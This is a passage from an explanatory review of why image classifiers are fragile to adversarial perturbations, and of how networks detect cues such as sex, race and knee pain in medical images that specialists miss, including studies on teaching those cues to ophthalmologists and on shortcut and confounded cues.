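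Nobody can yet vary superposition throughout a real network and see whether its robustness changes. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge this gap, which is the largest in the evidence. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) came closer in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* by controlling superposition in one layer. They narrowed the layer just before the network's final answer, which forces the directions for different categories to overlap.

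They began with an artificial task in which each input lists the evidence for several categories and the correct answer is the category with the most evidence, so they could recalculate the correct answer after every attack. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were categories, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. When the layer had only two dimensions, robust accuracy fell from 98.7 percent with two categories to 11.1 percent with eight. Some of that fall could be due to the task getting harder, but the failure of all 1,000 attacks shows that removing the overlap can remove the vulnerability when nothing else is causing it.

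The results for photographs were very different. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks to sort CIFAR-10 images into ten categories through layers of different widths, and attacked them with a budget of 2/255:

| Dimensions before the final answer | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack | Correlation between overlap and side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 11.5% | 0.89 |
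| 3 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 0.81 |
| 5 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 0.59 |
| 10 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 0.16 |

The last column shows how well the overlap between the categories' directions predicts an attack's effect on the scores of categories it isn't aimed at. For example, an attack that changed the network's answer from "truck" to "car" also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse". In the narrowest layer, the overlap predicted these side effects very well.

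Widening the layer from two dimensions to ten removed most of the overlap, but accuracy under attack rose by only about two percentage points. This is evidence against superposition in this layer as the main cause of the vulnerability, though superposition in earlier layers, which the experiment did not control, could still be responsible. The networks' resistance to ordinary corruption, such as blur, did improve with width, so Stevinson and colleagues reasonably conclude that vulnerability to attack is not just a lack of capacity.

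Superposition isn't necessary for fragility. Goodfellow and colleagues' linear classifier for handwritten 3s and 7s was easy to attack, even though it computes a single total and stores no other features that could interfere with the answer. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient to cause vulnerability.

### The size of a network's categories

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) define a network's perceptual manifold for a category as the set of all possible images to which the network assigns that category with a probability above a threshold, usually 90 percent. To sample the set for "cat", for example, they start with an image of random noise and repeatedly adjust its pixels to raise the probability of "cat" until it passes the threshold.

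They then estimate how many dimensions the samples occupy. The participation ratio is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_D²)

where D is the number of pixel values and each λ is the variance of the samples along one of D independent directions. If the images vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the rest, the ratio is 10. Weak directions count for little. One direction with a variance of 100 and a hundred directions with a variance of 1 give a ratio of only about 4.

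For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for natural photographs of a single category. A second method, which compares the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for photographs. For a standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the participation ratio was over 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs.

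Salvatore and colleagues argue that this makes a network fragile because a set that fills almost all of the available space lies close to every point in it. Two images chosen as random points in a space of D pixel values between 0 and 1 have an expected squared distance of D/6, or 512 for CIFAR-10. If one image can move freely in d of those dimensions, it can match the other in all d, and the expected squared distance falls to (D − d)/6.

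Real categories have a limited extent, so Salvatore and colleagues modelled them as ellipsoids. The squared distance to a category fell from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for ones that used every dimension. Even a squared distance of 50 means changing each pixel value by about 33 steps out of 255, four times the usual limit. The model explains why more dimensions should bring a category closer, but not why changes as small as 1/255 are enough.

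CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, gave similar results. Salvatore and colleagues searched for images that CLIP matched to captions such as "a photo of a bedroom" or to a string of random letters. The participation ratio was above 135,000 in every case, and all the images looked like noise. So the size of the set of matching images had no evident connection with the caption's meaning.

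However, Salvatore and colleagues set an unusually high threshold for a match. They required a similarity score of 0.6, while photographs typically score about 0.3 against simple captions. Most real photographs of bedrooms would therefore fall outside the set that is supposed to represent bedrooms for CLIP.

The explanation implies that more robust networks have smaller categories. Salvatore and colleagues tested 18 CIFAR-10 networks and found that those with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional categories, and that random images were further from them. Even the most robust networks had an average participation ratio of about 250, far above the 10 for photographs. People could recognise the samples for "horse", "dog" and "deer" from a network with 71 percent robust accuracy, where the ratios were 140, 133 and 80. They could not recognise samples from a network with 43 percent robust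 accuracy and ratios above 1,300.

### What the comparison with people leaves out

Salvatore and colleagues used photographs of cats as a substitute for measuring which images people would accept as cats. But people also recognise cats in drawings, photographs with strange colours and pictures covered with faint noise.

Noisy cat pictures can't explain the gap between participation ratios of 10 and 3,060. In strict geometric terms, if a person accepts every slightly altered version of a cat photograph, their "cat" category has all 3,072 dimensions, just as a network's does. But weak variation barely affects the participation ratio. Adding independent noise with a twentieth of the photographs' variance would raise the ratio from 10 to about 11, and noise as strong as the photographs' own variation would raise it to only about 40.

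A more serious problem is that the network's samples began as random noise, while the photographs came from cameras. A million images of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, almost exactly the standard network's 3,060. The network's ratio therefore mainly shows that the search hardly had to change the noise before the network classified it as a cat. If the search had started from photographs of dogs and trucks, it would have hardly changed those either, because the network is so fragile, and the samples' ratio would probably have been close to that of the photographs.

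This also weakens the test with 18 networks. The harder a network is to fool, the more the search has to change the noise, which increases the distance and usually lowers the participation ratio. The measurements are therefore closely tied to robustness, and their agreement is weak evidence that high dimension causes fragility. Salvatore and colleagues repeated the distance measurements starting from photographs and found much the same pattern, so at least the distances do not depend on starting from noise.

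A different method can even reverse the result. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) cut random slices through the space of possible images and searched each slice for an image the network confidently assigned to a category. If small slices were enough to find one, the category must have many dimensions. They concluded that more robust networks had higher-dimensional categories. Salvatore and colleagues found the opposite, although two researchers worked on both studies. The findings don't strictly contradict each other, because Fort and colleagues tested robustness to corrupted data instead of deliberate attacks. But together they show that a category has no single "dimension" that rises or falls with every kind of robustness.

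People and networks do still differ. A small change to almost any image of random noise can make a standard network confidently call it a cat, but people don't see cats in static. A fair measurement of the human category would also start from noise and search for images that people call cats, using their answers to guide the search.

### Why attacks transfer

Attacks designed for one network often fool another, and the three explanations differ on why:

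| Explanation | Why a small change works | When an attack should transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Non-robust features | It alters faint patterns that predict the label | When both networks have learned the same patterns |
| Superposition | Many small false activations add up | When both networks arrange overlapping features similarly |
| Perceptual manifolds | Every image lies close to every category | No clear prediction |

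Perceptual manifolds explain why an attack can succeed on each network separately, but not why the same perturbation would work on both. An image of a cat might lie close to the "deer" manifold in two networks, but in a different direction in each.

Elhage and colleagues suggested that different networks might arrange their features similarly if the arrangement depends on which features occur together in the data. Stevinson and colleagues tested this in their artificial task by changing how often evidence for different categories appeared together. When the evidence was independent, each network arranged the categories differently, and only 5 percent of attacks transferred. When evidence for categories appeared in pairs, 33 percent transferred. When the pattern linked all the categories in a ring, the networks arranged them almost identically, and 98 percent transferred. The networks learned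 the same task in every case, so having the same features was not enough for attacks to transfer.

Photographs contain many features that occur together, such as fur and ears, so we would expect attacks to transfer whether superposition or non-robust features cause them. A better test would use networks that have learned the same features but arranged them differently. Stevinson and colleagues may have found such networks. When they started with a network already trained on millions of other photographs, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was nearly perfect, and the arrangement of categories varied randomly between training runs. Attacks should rarely transfer between these networks if superposition in the final layer explains transfer, but often if shared patterns in the photographs explain it.

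Each explanation also fits some existing results better than others. Gorton and Lewis suggest that Ilyas and colleagues' new networks could learn from apparently mislabelled images because the perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful features. But a new network would learn nothing about photographs from interference peculiar to the first, so their explanation works only if the two networks arrange their features in much the same way. A pattern that really does accompany deer in photographs is a simpler explanation. Superposition better explains Nakkiran's perturbations, which fooled one network but not others trained on the same photographs, because networks with the same features could still arrange them differently.

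All three explanations could be partly true. Photographs may contain thousands of faint patterns that predict the label, networks may store them in overlapping directions, and together these may leave each category close to every image. Perceptual manifolds would then describe the result of fragility more than its cause. Salvatore and colleagues object that robust networks shrink their whole categories as well as ignoring particular features. This does not rule out non-robust features, because a network that ignored thousands of faint patterns would less readily classify noise as a cat, so its measured categories would shrink too.

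The explanations have different implications for how to make a network robust. If interference were the whole problem, giving every feature its own direction would solve it. But if the patterns in the photographs are themselves fragile, a network that uses them will stay fragile even if each has its own direction.

### Saliency maps and faithful explanations

A saliency map is meant to show which parts of a picture most affect a network's answer. In the simplest kind, the larger a pixel's entry in the gradient, whether positive or negative, the brighter the pixel. These maps tend to look like scattered noise for standard networks, but Tsipras and colleagues found that they follow edges and the outlines of objects for adversarially trained networks.

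The model with one strong cue and 3,072 weak ones suggests why. A classifier that averages the weak cues depends equally on all of them, so its map has no bright region. If the useful pattern is a fine texture, neighbouring pixels push the answer in opposite directions, and the map looks like static even though every part of the pattern matters.

An adversarially trained classifier would drop the weak cues, because an attacker can reverse them, so its map would show only the strong cue. In photographs, large shapes and strong edges are more likely to survive an attack than faint texture, and they are also the features people recognise on a map.

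Ilyas and colleagues argue that if a network relies on non-robust features, no explanation of its decisions can be both faithful and meaningful. A faithful explanation reflects what the network actually used, and a meaningful one makes sense to people. Methods that clean up a noisy map may make it more convincing by hiding the patterns behind the answer. Ilyas and colleagues think researchers who want readable explanations have to change how they train the network.

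A simple map of the weak cues can mislead by leaving out almost all of the reason for the network's accuracy. Suppose it highlights only 31 of the 3,072 pixels, about 1 percent. A person could easily study so few, but those pixels alone would give the right label only 61 percent of the time, compared with 99.7 percent for the full set.

The argument is strong for explanations that point to pixels, but a noisy map does not prove that a network uses real patterns that people cannot see. The gradient describes how the network responds to very small changes, and Crawford and colleagues found that the smallest successful perturbations mostly exploit faults specific to one network. Some of the noise may come from those faults, in which case smoothing it away could make the map more faithful to what the network uses in ordinary pictures.

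People may also be unable to read a network's features because the features are packed together, not because they are inherently strange. Gorton and Lewis therefore expect progress on robustness and on interpretability to go together. Separating the overlapping features should reveal properties that people can name if they are right. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, some of the separated patterns would still predict the label but mean nothing to a person.

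Early attempts at separation do not settle the matter. Stevinson and colleagues passed the activations of a CLIP image network through autoencoders with 49,152 dictionary entries. Accuracy on the attacked images rose from zero to only 1 or 2 percent at three of the layers and 11 percent at the last one they tested. The dictionaries had evidently kept most of what made the attack work, so it should be possible to examine the relevant entries. But an entry that seems to make sense may still be misleading. Shi and colleagues cite 2021 work by Bolukbasi and colleagues, who looked at the examples that most strongly activated particular directions in a network. Coherent themes appeared about as often for random directions as for the network's own neurons.

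Maps from an adversarially trained network are more readable, but they explain only that network's decisions, not those of the standard network, which is usually more accurate. A network with readable maps may also still judge pictures differently from people, since Reznik and colleagues found a clear gap even with adversarially trained networks.

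## Distinctions that specialists cannot make

Networks have found information in medical images that specialists did not think was there. From a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, a network can usually tell whether a patient is male or female. Other networks can identify a patient's self-reported race from a chest X-ray, or predict knee pain that the standard way of grading X-rays misses. A high score alone does not show that a network does better than people. Even when a network does do better, the reason may be that nobody had ever looked for the cue.

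### What it takes to beat a specialist

The labels must not come from people's reading of the images. Suppose a doctor labels scans as healthy or diseased and is right 85 percent of the time, while a network is right 95 percent of the time and makes its mistakes independently. The two agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the network's measured accuracy is

0.95 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.15 = 81.5%

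If researchers score networks against a doctor's labels, a network that copies all the doctor's mistakes will score 100 percent, and a more accurate one will score lower. To show that a network outperforms doctors, researchers need labels from another source, such as the sex listed in a patient's records, the patient's own report of race or pain, or a heart attack that happens years later.

Researchers also have to test how well specialists answer the same question about comparable images, ideally after letting them practise with the correct answers, because the network has had thousands of labelled examples. If specialists fail without practice, the reason may only be that their medical training never covered the question. This applies Firestone's distinction between performance and competence to doctors.

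Finally, some of the test images should come from hospitals or clinics that supplied none of the training images. Otherwise, the network's score may depend on something specific to one collection.

A network could meet all these conditions and still use a cue that people can see. Some cues are too faint for the eye, such as a difference of one grey level, and others are spread too widely for anyone to add up the evidence by looking. But a cue can also be visible and still unknown to medicine. Doctors have had no reason to look for signs of a patient's sex in photographs of the retina, for example, because they can learn it in other ways. Using such a cue doesn't require greater sensitivity than a person's. The most direct way to test whether people can see a cue is to teach it to them. If they can use it after a short lesson, they had missed it before because they didn't know what to look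 for, not because of their eyesight.

### A patient's sex in a photograph of the retina

In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained networks on about 1.78 million retinal photographs from 284,335 patients. The patients came from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and EyePACS, an American service that screens for diabetic eye disease. The averaged predictions of ten networks distinguished male from female patients with an AUC of 0.97, both on 12,026 new patients from UK Biobank and on 999 from EyePACS. The networks also predicted the age of the UK Biobank patients with an average error of 3.3 years, compared with 7.1 years for always guessing the mean age.

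Other traits were much harder to predict. The AUC for smoking was 0.71, and the networks explained 13 percent of the variation in body mass index and 9 percent of the variation in a blood test for long-term sugar levels.

Poplin and colleagues compared the networks with guessing because no established figure existed for people. They tested the networks on new patients from the same two programmes that had supplied the training images. They argue that the similar results in both groups make the predictions likely to hold elsewhere, but this is weak evidence because the networks had already learned from both programmes.

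Three years later, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* that nobody had yet replicated the result. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) came close in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, with an AUC of 0.93. According to the review *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*, their network's accuracy fell from 86.5 percent on UK Biobank photographs to 78.6 percent on photographs from another source. That is still far better than guessing, so most of the ability carried over. The review also describes a network by Munk and colleagues that reached an AUC of 0.80 with photographs and 0.90 with three-dimensional scans of the retina.

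In 2023, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues supplied the missing human baseline in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*. They showed 26 ophthalmologists 100 pairs of retinal photographs, one male and one female in each pair, and asked them to pick the male one. The ophthalmologists were right 51.6 percent of the time, and 31 people with no experience of such photographs were right 52.0 percent of the time. The margin of error for the ophthalmologists is about 2.6 points, so their true average is unlikely to be above 54 percent. The share of correct choices in a test like this is equivalent to an AUC, so the ophthalmologists scored about 0.52. Poplin and colleagues' networks scored 0.97, though on different photographs.

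The size of the training set seems to matter a great deal. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, compare several networks, including a new one for patients whose retinas show damage from diabetes:

| Network | Training photographs | AUC for sex |
|---|---|---|
| Poplin and colleagues | 1,779,020 | 0.97 |
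| Korot and colleagues | 173,819 | 0.93 |
| Delavari and colleagues, healthy eyes | 3,306 | 0.73 |
| Delavari and colleagues, eyes with diabetic damage | 2,071 | 0.75 |

The relationship is not exact, since in the same comparison a network trained on 2,170 photographs reached 0.60 while another trained on 1,746 reached 0.71. Still, the large gap in scores between training on a few thousand photographs and training on more than a hundred thousand suggests that much of the information lies in cues too weak to learn from a small set.

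A rough calculation shows how much evidence the smaller networks may miss. If a network's scores for men and women follow bell curves of equal width, the distance between the two averages is

d′ = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUC)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share of the bell curve back into a number of standard deviations. An AUC of 0.73 gives a d′ of about 0.87, and an AUC of 0.97 gives about 2.66. As with the efficiency of human observers, the amount of evidence is proportional to the square of d′. By this measure, the network trained on 3,306 photographs used only about a tenth as much evidence as Poplin and colleagues' networks. The two studies used different cameras and patients, so the true figure could be quite different.

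People can see some of the differences between men's and women's retinas. Delavari and colleagues describe a study by Yamashita and colleagues that compared about 40 retinal measurements, including features of the blood vessels and of the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. A rule combining the measurements that differed predicted sex correctly 77.9 percent of the time. Under the bell-curve assumption, an AUC of 0.97 corresponds to an accuracy of about 91 percent, so features that clinicians already know how to measure could account for much of what the networks achieve. However, some of the differences may be due to chance, because Yamashita and colleagues did not correct for making about 40 comparisons, and nobody has shown that the networks use the same features.

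Saliency maps for sex also mostly highlighted the optic disc, according to ophthalmologists who examined 100 of Poplin and colleagues' maps without knowing what each network was predicting. But Poplin and colleagues made these maps with a separate, smaller and less powerful network, so the maps suggest where some information about sex can be found, not necessarily what produced the AUC of 0.97.

### Self-reported race in X-rays and other scans

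For race, the evidence from other hospitals is much better, but there is no measured human baseline. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks on three collections of chest X-rays, each with more than 220,000 images from over 50,000 patients. The labels, which included Asian, Black and white, came from the patients' own reports of their race. Gichoya and colleagues treat race as a social category, not a biological one.

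On new patients from the same collection, the networks reached AUCs of 0.94 to 0.99. Gichoya and colleagues then tested the networks on the two collections they had not been trained on, and the AUCs were still between 0.91 and 0.98. In chest CT scans, which combine X-rays into a series of cross-sections, the AUC for distinguishing Black from white patients was 0.96 in the original collection and 0.87 and 0.90 in two others. With mammograms it was 0.81.

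The claim that doctors cannot do this rests on what Gichoya and colleagues call a widely held but "tacit" belief among radiologists. They did not test radiologists. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) says more cautiously that radiologists are either incapable of the task or not trained for it. The ophthalmologists' results make it plausible that untrained radiologists would do little better than guess, but not that they would still fail after practice.

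Gichoya and colleagues tried to find out what the networks were using in two ways. They gave simple classifiers information that might act as a stand-in for race, and they removed parts of the images:

| Information available | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Complete chest X-ray | 0.94–0.99 |
| Body mass index alone | 0.52–0.55 |
| Diagnoses alone | 0.52–0.61 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and body build together | 0.64–0.65 |
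| X-ray with the brightness of bone clipped | 0.94–0.96 |
| X-ray with added noise | 0.74–0.80 |
| Blurred X-ray | 0.64–0.72 |
| X-ray with the areas marked by a saliency map hidden | 0.67 or more |

The networks did well on patients with no diagnosed problem and within groups of patients with similar body mass index, so differences in recorded disease or weight explain little by themselves. Breast density and age together gave an AUC of 0.61, compared with 0.81 for mammograms.

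These tests rule out the recorded numbers as explanations more convincingly than the physical traits behind them. Two people with the same body mass index can have very different builds, and a network can use the shape of the whole chest. Gichoya and colleagues acknowledge that clipping the brightest pixels may have left some bone visible, and that many such physical features together could explain part of the result. When they trained a network on data in which diseases were equally common across the groups, the AUC was only 0.75, which suggests that disease may matter more than the other tests imply. The balanced data may have contained fewer images, but the main paper does not explain the drop.

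Gichoya and colleagues filtered X-rays to separate coarse from fine detail, much as Wang and colleagues did with ordinary photographs. Networks trained only on fine detail still performed well when the images looked so empty that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays. Networks trained only on coarse detail also did well until the filter badly degraded the images.

Shrinking the images gave a similar result. The AUC stayed above 0.95 for images of 160 by 160 pixels or larger. It fell at lower resolutions, but was still above chance at 4 by 4 pixels.

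The cue was not confined to one part of the image either. Networks did almost as well with any one square of a three-by-three grid removed, and in most cases a single square was enough to match the result for the whole image. They did better with the area outside the lungs than with the lungs alone, but best with both.

The information is therefore spread out, and many parts of the image carry much the same evidence. It is less clear that people cannot see it. The nearly blank images show that networks can use fine detail that means nothing to a radiologist, but those images had lost everything a radiologist would normally look at. The coarse images worked too, so fine detail is not the only source. A person might learn to recognise something in the coarse images, but nobody has tested this.

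Jabbour and colleagues were less successful at predicting race from X-rays, obtaining an AUC of only 0.66 with images of 1,296 patients from a single institution. Gichoya and colleagues suggest this was because Jabbour and colleagues had trained most of the network on other collections and adjusted only its final layers. Gichoya and colleagues' own networks performed well even when all the training images came from one hospital or one type of equipment, although this does not settle whether recording conditions contribute to the signal.

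A network that can recognise race does not necessarily use it when detecting disease. According to Glocker and colleagues, Gichoya and colleagues took a network trained to detect disease, kept its internal summaries of the images, and trained a new final layer to predict race from them. The new layer could predict race, and Gichoya's team concluded that there is a risk of disease detectors using race in their decisions.

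Glocker and colleagues object that two tasks can share the same features but combine them differently. For example, a network could detect disease from the sum of two internal numbers, while the difference between them varied with race. A new final layer could predict race from the same two numbers, even though race had no effect on the diagnosis. The risk remains, but this test cannot show that a particular network uses race.

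### Knee pain that the standard grade misses

Glocker and colleagues also mention a network that predicted patients' knee pain from X-rays. The researchers who built it were studying osteoarthritis, in which the tissues of a joint break down. They wanted to explain why Black patients in the United States report much more knee pain than other patients, even when radiologists grade their X-rays as equally severe. The extra pain might come from causes outside the knee, such as stress, or from something inside it that the grade doesn't capture.

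The standard grade, which runs from 0 to 4, was developed decades ago in white British populations, so it may overlook signs that matter for other patients. The researchers trained the network mainly to predict the pain score that patients gave for each knee, rather than only to reproduce the grade. They used 25,049 observations, each of one knee at one visit, from 2,877 people who had osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it, and tested the network on 11,320 observations from 1,295 others.

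They then calculated how much of the difference in pain between groups disappeared when they compared patients with the same severity, according to either the grade or the network:

| Groups compared | Difference in pain, out of 100 | Accounted for by the standard grade | Accounted for by the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black patients and others | 10.6 points | 9% | 43% |
| Incomes below and above $50,000 | 4.2 points | 16% | 32% |
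| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 points | 8% | 30% |

In this study, radiologists graded the damage to the joint but were not asked to predict pain. To compare them with the network more fairly, the researchers converted each grade into the best available prediction of pain. The grades explained 10 percent of the variation in pain. The network's predictions explained 16 percent, and still explained 15 percent when sorted into five levels to match the coarseness of the grade. The network's predictions therefore reflected information that the grade leaves out, but radiologists who had practised predicting pain might have found some of it too.

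The network also predicted later pain. Among patients who started with the same pain score, those whose X-rays it rated one standard deviation worse had 1.5 times the odds of severe pain at follow-up visits. This makes it less likely that the network was only detecting differences in how people fill in a questionnaire on a given day.

To test the method at new sites, the researchers trained each network on data from four of the study's five recruitment sites and tested it on the remaining one. On average, the networks accounted for 31 percent of the racial difference in pain at the new sites, compared with 7 percent for the standard grade. But all five sites belonged to the same study, and the researchers say the result still needs testing in independent populations.

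Gichoya and colleagues' later findings suggest another possible explanation. If a network can recognise race in a knee X-ray, it could add the average difference in pain to its prediction for every Black patient. This would remove much of the racial gap from the statistics, even if the network had found nothing wrong in the knee.

The researchers checked that the network was not just predicting race or social status. It predicted pain better than the grade did within every racial, income and education group they examined. This shows that the network had learned something about pain itself, but some of the 43 percent may still come from something other than the knee.

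A version trained without any Black patients provides better evidence. It could not have learned that Black patients report more pain, yet it still accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial difference in pain as the standard grade did. At least part of the effect therefore seems to come from real signs in the knee. Networks trained on equally large but diverse sets accounted for an average of 4.9 times as much as the standard grade. The researchers attribute the improvement to learning from more varied patients, but recognising race could also have contributed.

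There is little reason to think these signs are too faint to see. In the researchers' example, the network depended most on the joint space and the area around it, where radiologists already look. The features that radiologists routinely grade explained 73 percent of the variation in the network's scores. The researchers could not identify what explained the rest, which may include subtle texture or visible damage that the grading system does not count.

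### Turning a hidden cue into a lesson

A cue that a network discovers is more useful to doctors if they can learn to see it themselves. Researchers can try to locate the cue, exaggerate it until people notice it, measure it in new images, and test whether people who learn about it make better judgements.

Researchers can locate a cue by building a network that cannot combine distant parts of a picture in complicated ways. BagNet, for example, scores many small patches separately and averages the scores, so researchers can see exactly how much each patch contributed. Delavari and colleagues describe a study that used BagNet to predict sex from photographs of the retina. Most of the evidence for "male" came from the optic disc, and most of the evidence for "female" from the macula, the area responsible for sharp central vision. The researchers who ran the study could not say how these areas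 differed between the sexes.

Delavari and colleagues therefore also exaggerated the differences. They started with a real photograph and adjusted its pixels to make their network respond more strongly to it as male or as female. The method is similar to making an adversarial example, but with added constraints to discourage meaningless noise. The "male" versions gained thick, tube-like structures that resembled blood vessels, and their optic discs became sharper. In the "female" versions, the discs faded.

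Such pictures can mislead, because Delavari and colleagues tried several settings and kept those that produced the most interpretable results, which could favour patterns that merely look sensible. They therefore used the pictures only as a source of ideas. From the pictures and saliency maps, they drew up 14 specific predictions, for example that men have larger optic discs or blood vessels with more branches.

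The researchers tested all 14 predictions on 100 photographs that had not been used to train the network, and nine held up. They tested those nine on another 400 photographs, this time correcting for the number of comparisons, and five held up. In men, the blood vessels were longer in total, with more branches and more points where branches meet. The vessels also covered more of the upper outer part of the retina, and the area around the optic disc was darker.

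These five findings are not independent, because a longer network of vessels usually has more branches and meeting points. The exaggerated pictures had also suggested that men's optic discs were larger, brighter and sharper at the edge, but brightness and sharpness failed the first test and size failed the second. If the researchers had not tested these predictions on new photographs, they might have taught doctors several differences that do not exist.

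Delavari and colleagues then gave the ophthalmologists a lesson of about 15 minutes, with a short presentation on the verified differences followed by 50 practice pairs. The correct answer was shown after each pair. The ophthalmologists chose correctly about 74 percent of the time during practice. When they repeated the original test without feedback, they did significantly better than before, by 2.63 standard deviations, which is very large by the usual statistical standards.

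The network that had inspired the lesson had an AUC of 0.73 on photographs from the same hospital and 0.66 on those from a public collection. So with feedback, the ophthalmologists did about as well as the network, which is strong evidence that at least some of the cue was visible all along. It is weaker evidence about the networks with AUCs of 0.93 and 0.97, which may also use differences too faint or scattered to teach this way.

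The experiment does not show how much the named features helped. Everyone received both the presentation and the practice, so some people may have improved by picking up other differences from the 50 labelled pairs. A group that practised without the presentation would have separated the two effects. The lesson's success also does not prove that the network used these features. Researchers could test this by altering only the vessels in a photograph and checking whether the network's answer changes.

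Image generators can exaggerate a cue more cleanly. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) uses a generator called StylEx to change one attribute of a medical image at a time, choosing attributes that influence a classifier's answer. A person can compare the resulting images and try to name what changed. The study applied the method to photographs of the outside of the eye, photographs of the retina and chest X-rays. The classifiers predicted characteristics such as race and sex, and conditions such as high blood pressure.

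A panel then reviewed each attribute. It included technical specialists, medical specialists and experts on the social context of medicine, because a change in a picture might reflect a disease, a habit or the way a clinic collects its images. According to the study, the panel found associations that technical or clinical experts alone would probably have missed.

A convincing picture and an agreed explanation still need further testing. A generator can show only the differences it can produce, so it may leave out very faint textures. People may also recognise an exaggerated difference but be unable to find it in an ordinary image. Researchers can check this by measuring the attribute in new, unaltered images and testing people on them, as Delavari and colleagues did.

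Delavari and colleagues' 2025 study of diabetic eyes stopped at an earlier stage. The saliency maps highlighted the macula in women and the optic disc and outer blood vessels in men. They suggest that diabetes may damage men's and women's eyes differently, with women at greater risk of swelling in the macula and men at greater risk of abnormal new blood vessels. They matched the men and women for age, ethnicity, severity of disease and blood sugar, so those factors are unlikely to explain much of the result.

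But the earlier BagNet study, which was not designed to study diabetes, had found almost the same division between the optic disc and the macula, so the maps may show an ordinary difference between the sexes and not a difference in the disease. The maps also show only where the network found its evidence. Delavari and colleagues acknowledge that the maps cannot identify the features involved and that their hypothesis needs further testing.

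Researchers cannot always take even the first step of locating the cue. Gichoya and colleagues could not identify a particular feature using saliency maps or small patches, because their networks could make the distinction from almost any part of an X-ray. When the evidence is spread that widely, there may be no single sign to exaggerate or describe to a radiologist.

Another approach is to search for anything unusual, without first training a network to predict a label. *The Clinical Significance of Imaging Biomarkers Discoverable by Anomaly Detection Methods*, by Wittmann, Seeböck and colleagues, reviews this work on diseases of the retina. The methods can find known signs of disease without specialists marking them by hand. However, they work best on signs with strong contrast and clear outlines, which people are also most likely to notice, and still have difficulty with less distinct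 ones.

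## Where an invisible cue comes from

The ophthalmologists in Delavari and colleagues' study learned to use differences in blood vessels, which are part of the eye. Other cues that networks find come from the scanner, the way a laboratory stained a slide, or the mix of patients at a particular hospital, and have nothing to do with the subject of the picture. Such cues can predict a label almost perfectly until someone uses the network elsewhere.

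### Shortcuts and non-robust features

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in a particular dataset for reasons unrelated to what the label describes. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a framework for detecting shortcuts in medical networks, cites two examples. Some networks have used chest drains as a sign of a collapsed lung, although doctors insert the drains as treatment after diagnosing the collapse. In another study, the scanner's identity predicted hip fractures perfectly.

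Shortcuts are easy to confuse with non-robust features. A cue is a shortcut because of why it accompanies the label, and it is non-robust if a change within the perturbation budget can reverse it. All four combinations are possible:

| | Survives small pixel changes | Small pixel changes can reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Belongs to the subject | The outline of a dog's head, for the label "dog" | The faint trace of an image generator, for the label "AI-generated" |
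| Shortcut | The word "PNEUMONIA" on X-rays of abnormal lungs | The faint trace of a hospital's scanner, for the label "cancer" |

*Training calibration-based counterfactual explainers for deep learning models in medical image analysis* describes an experiment in which researchers added the printed word to the corner of every abnormal X-ray. Anyone can see the word, and changing the image by a few grey levels would not remove it.

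Whether a cue is a shortcut also depends on what the label describes. The trace an image generator leaves is relevant only when the label is about how the picture was made. If most of the cats in a collection were generated and most of the dogs were photographed, the same trace would be a shortcut for "cat".

Ilyas and colleagues showed that photographs contain fragile patterns that predict the label, but they did not show where those patterns come from. Their networks might have learned the texture of a deer's coat, or something about how people photograph deer and process the pictures. Their test on CIFAR-10.1 does not settle which, because those photographs came from the same archive of web images as CIFAR-10.

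### Differences between groups of patients

A network can appear to recognise one trait when it is really recognising another. Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, studied this by training a network on heart ultrasound videos from Stanford and testing it on new patients there and at Cedars-Sinai, a hospital in Los Angeles. The AUC for sex was 0.93 at Stanford and 0.85 at Cedars-Sinai. For race, the AUCs were only 0.71 to 0.74 at Stanford and 0.63 to 0.71 at Cedars-Sinai.

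Standard heart measurements vary with age and sex but hardly at all with race, so Duffy and colleagues suspected that the network was predicting race from other traits. They tested this by unbalancing the training data. In one version, 80 percent of the white patients were men and 80 percent of the other patients were women. As the imbalance grew, the AUC for race rose towards 0.84, the AUC for sex. Unbalancing the patients' ages had a similar effect, but changing the racial balance made little difference to predictions of age or sex.

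The size of this effect is easy to calculate. Suppose a network recognises only sex, with an AUC of 0.84, and the test patients are as unbalanced as the training patients. With the 80 percent imbalance, a random white patient and a random patient from the other group are a man and a woman in 64 percent of pairs, a woman and a man in 4 percent, and of the same sex in 32 percent. The AUC for race is then

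0.64 × 0.84 + 0.04 × 0.16 + 0.32 × 0.5 ≈ 0.70

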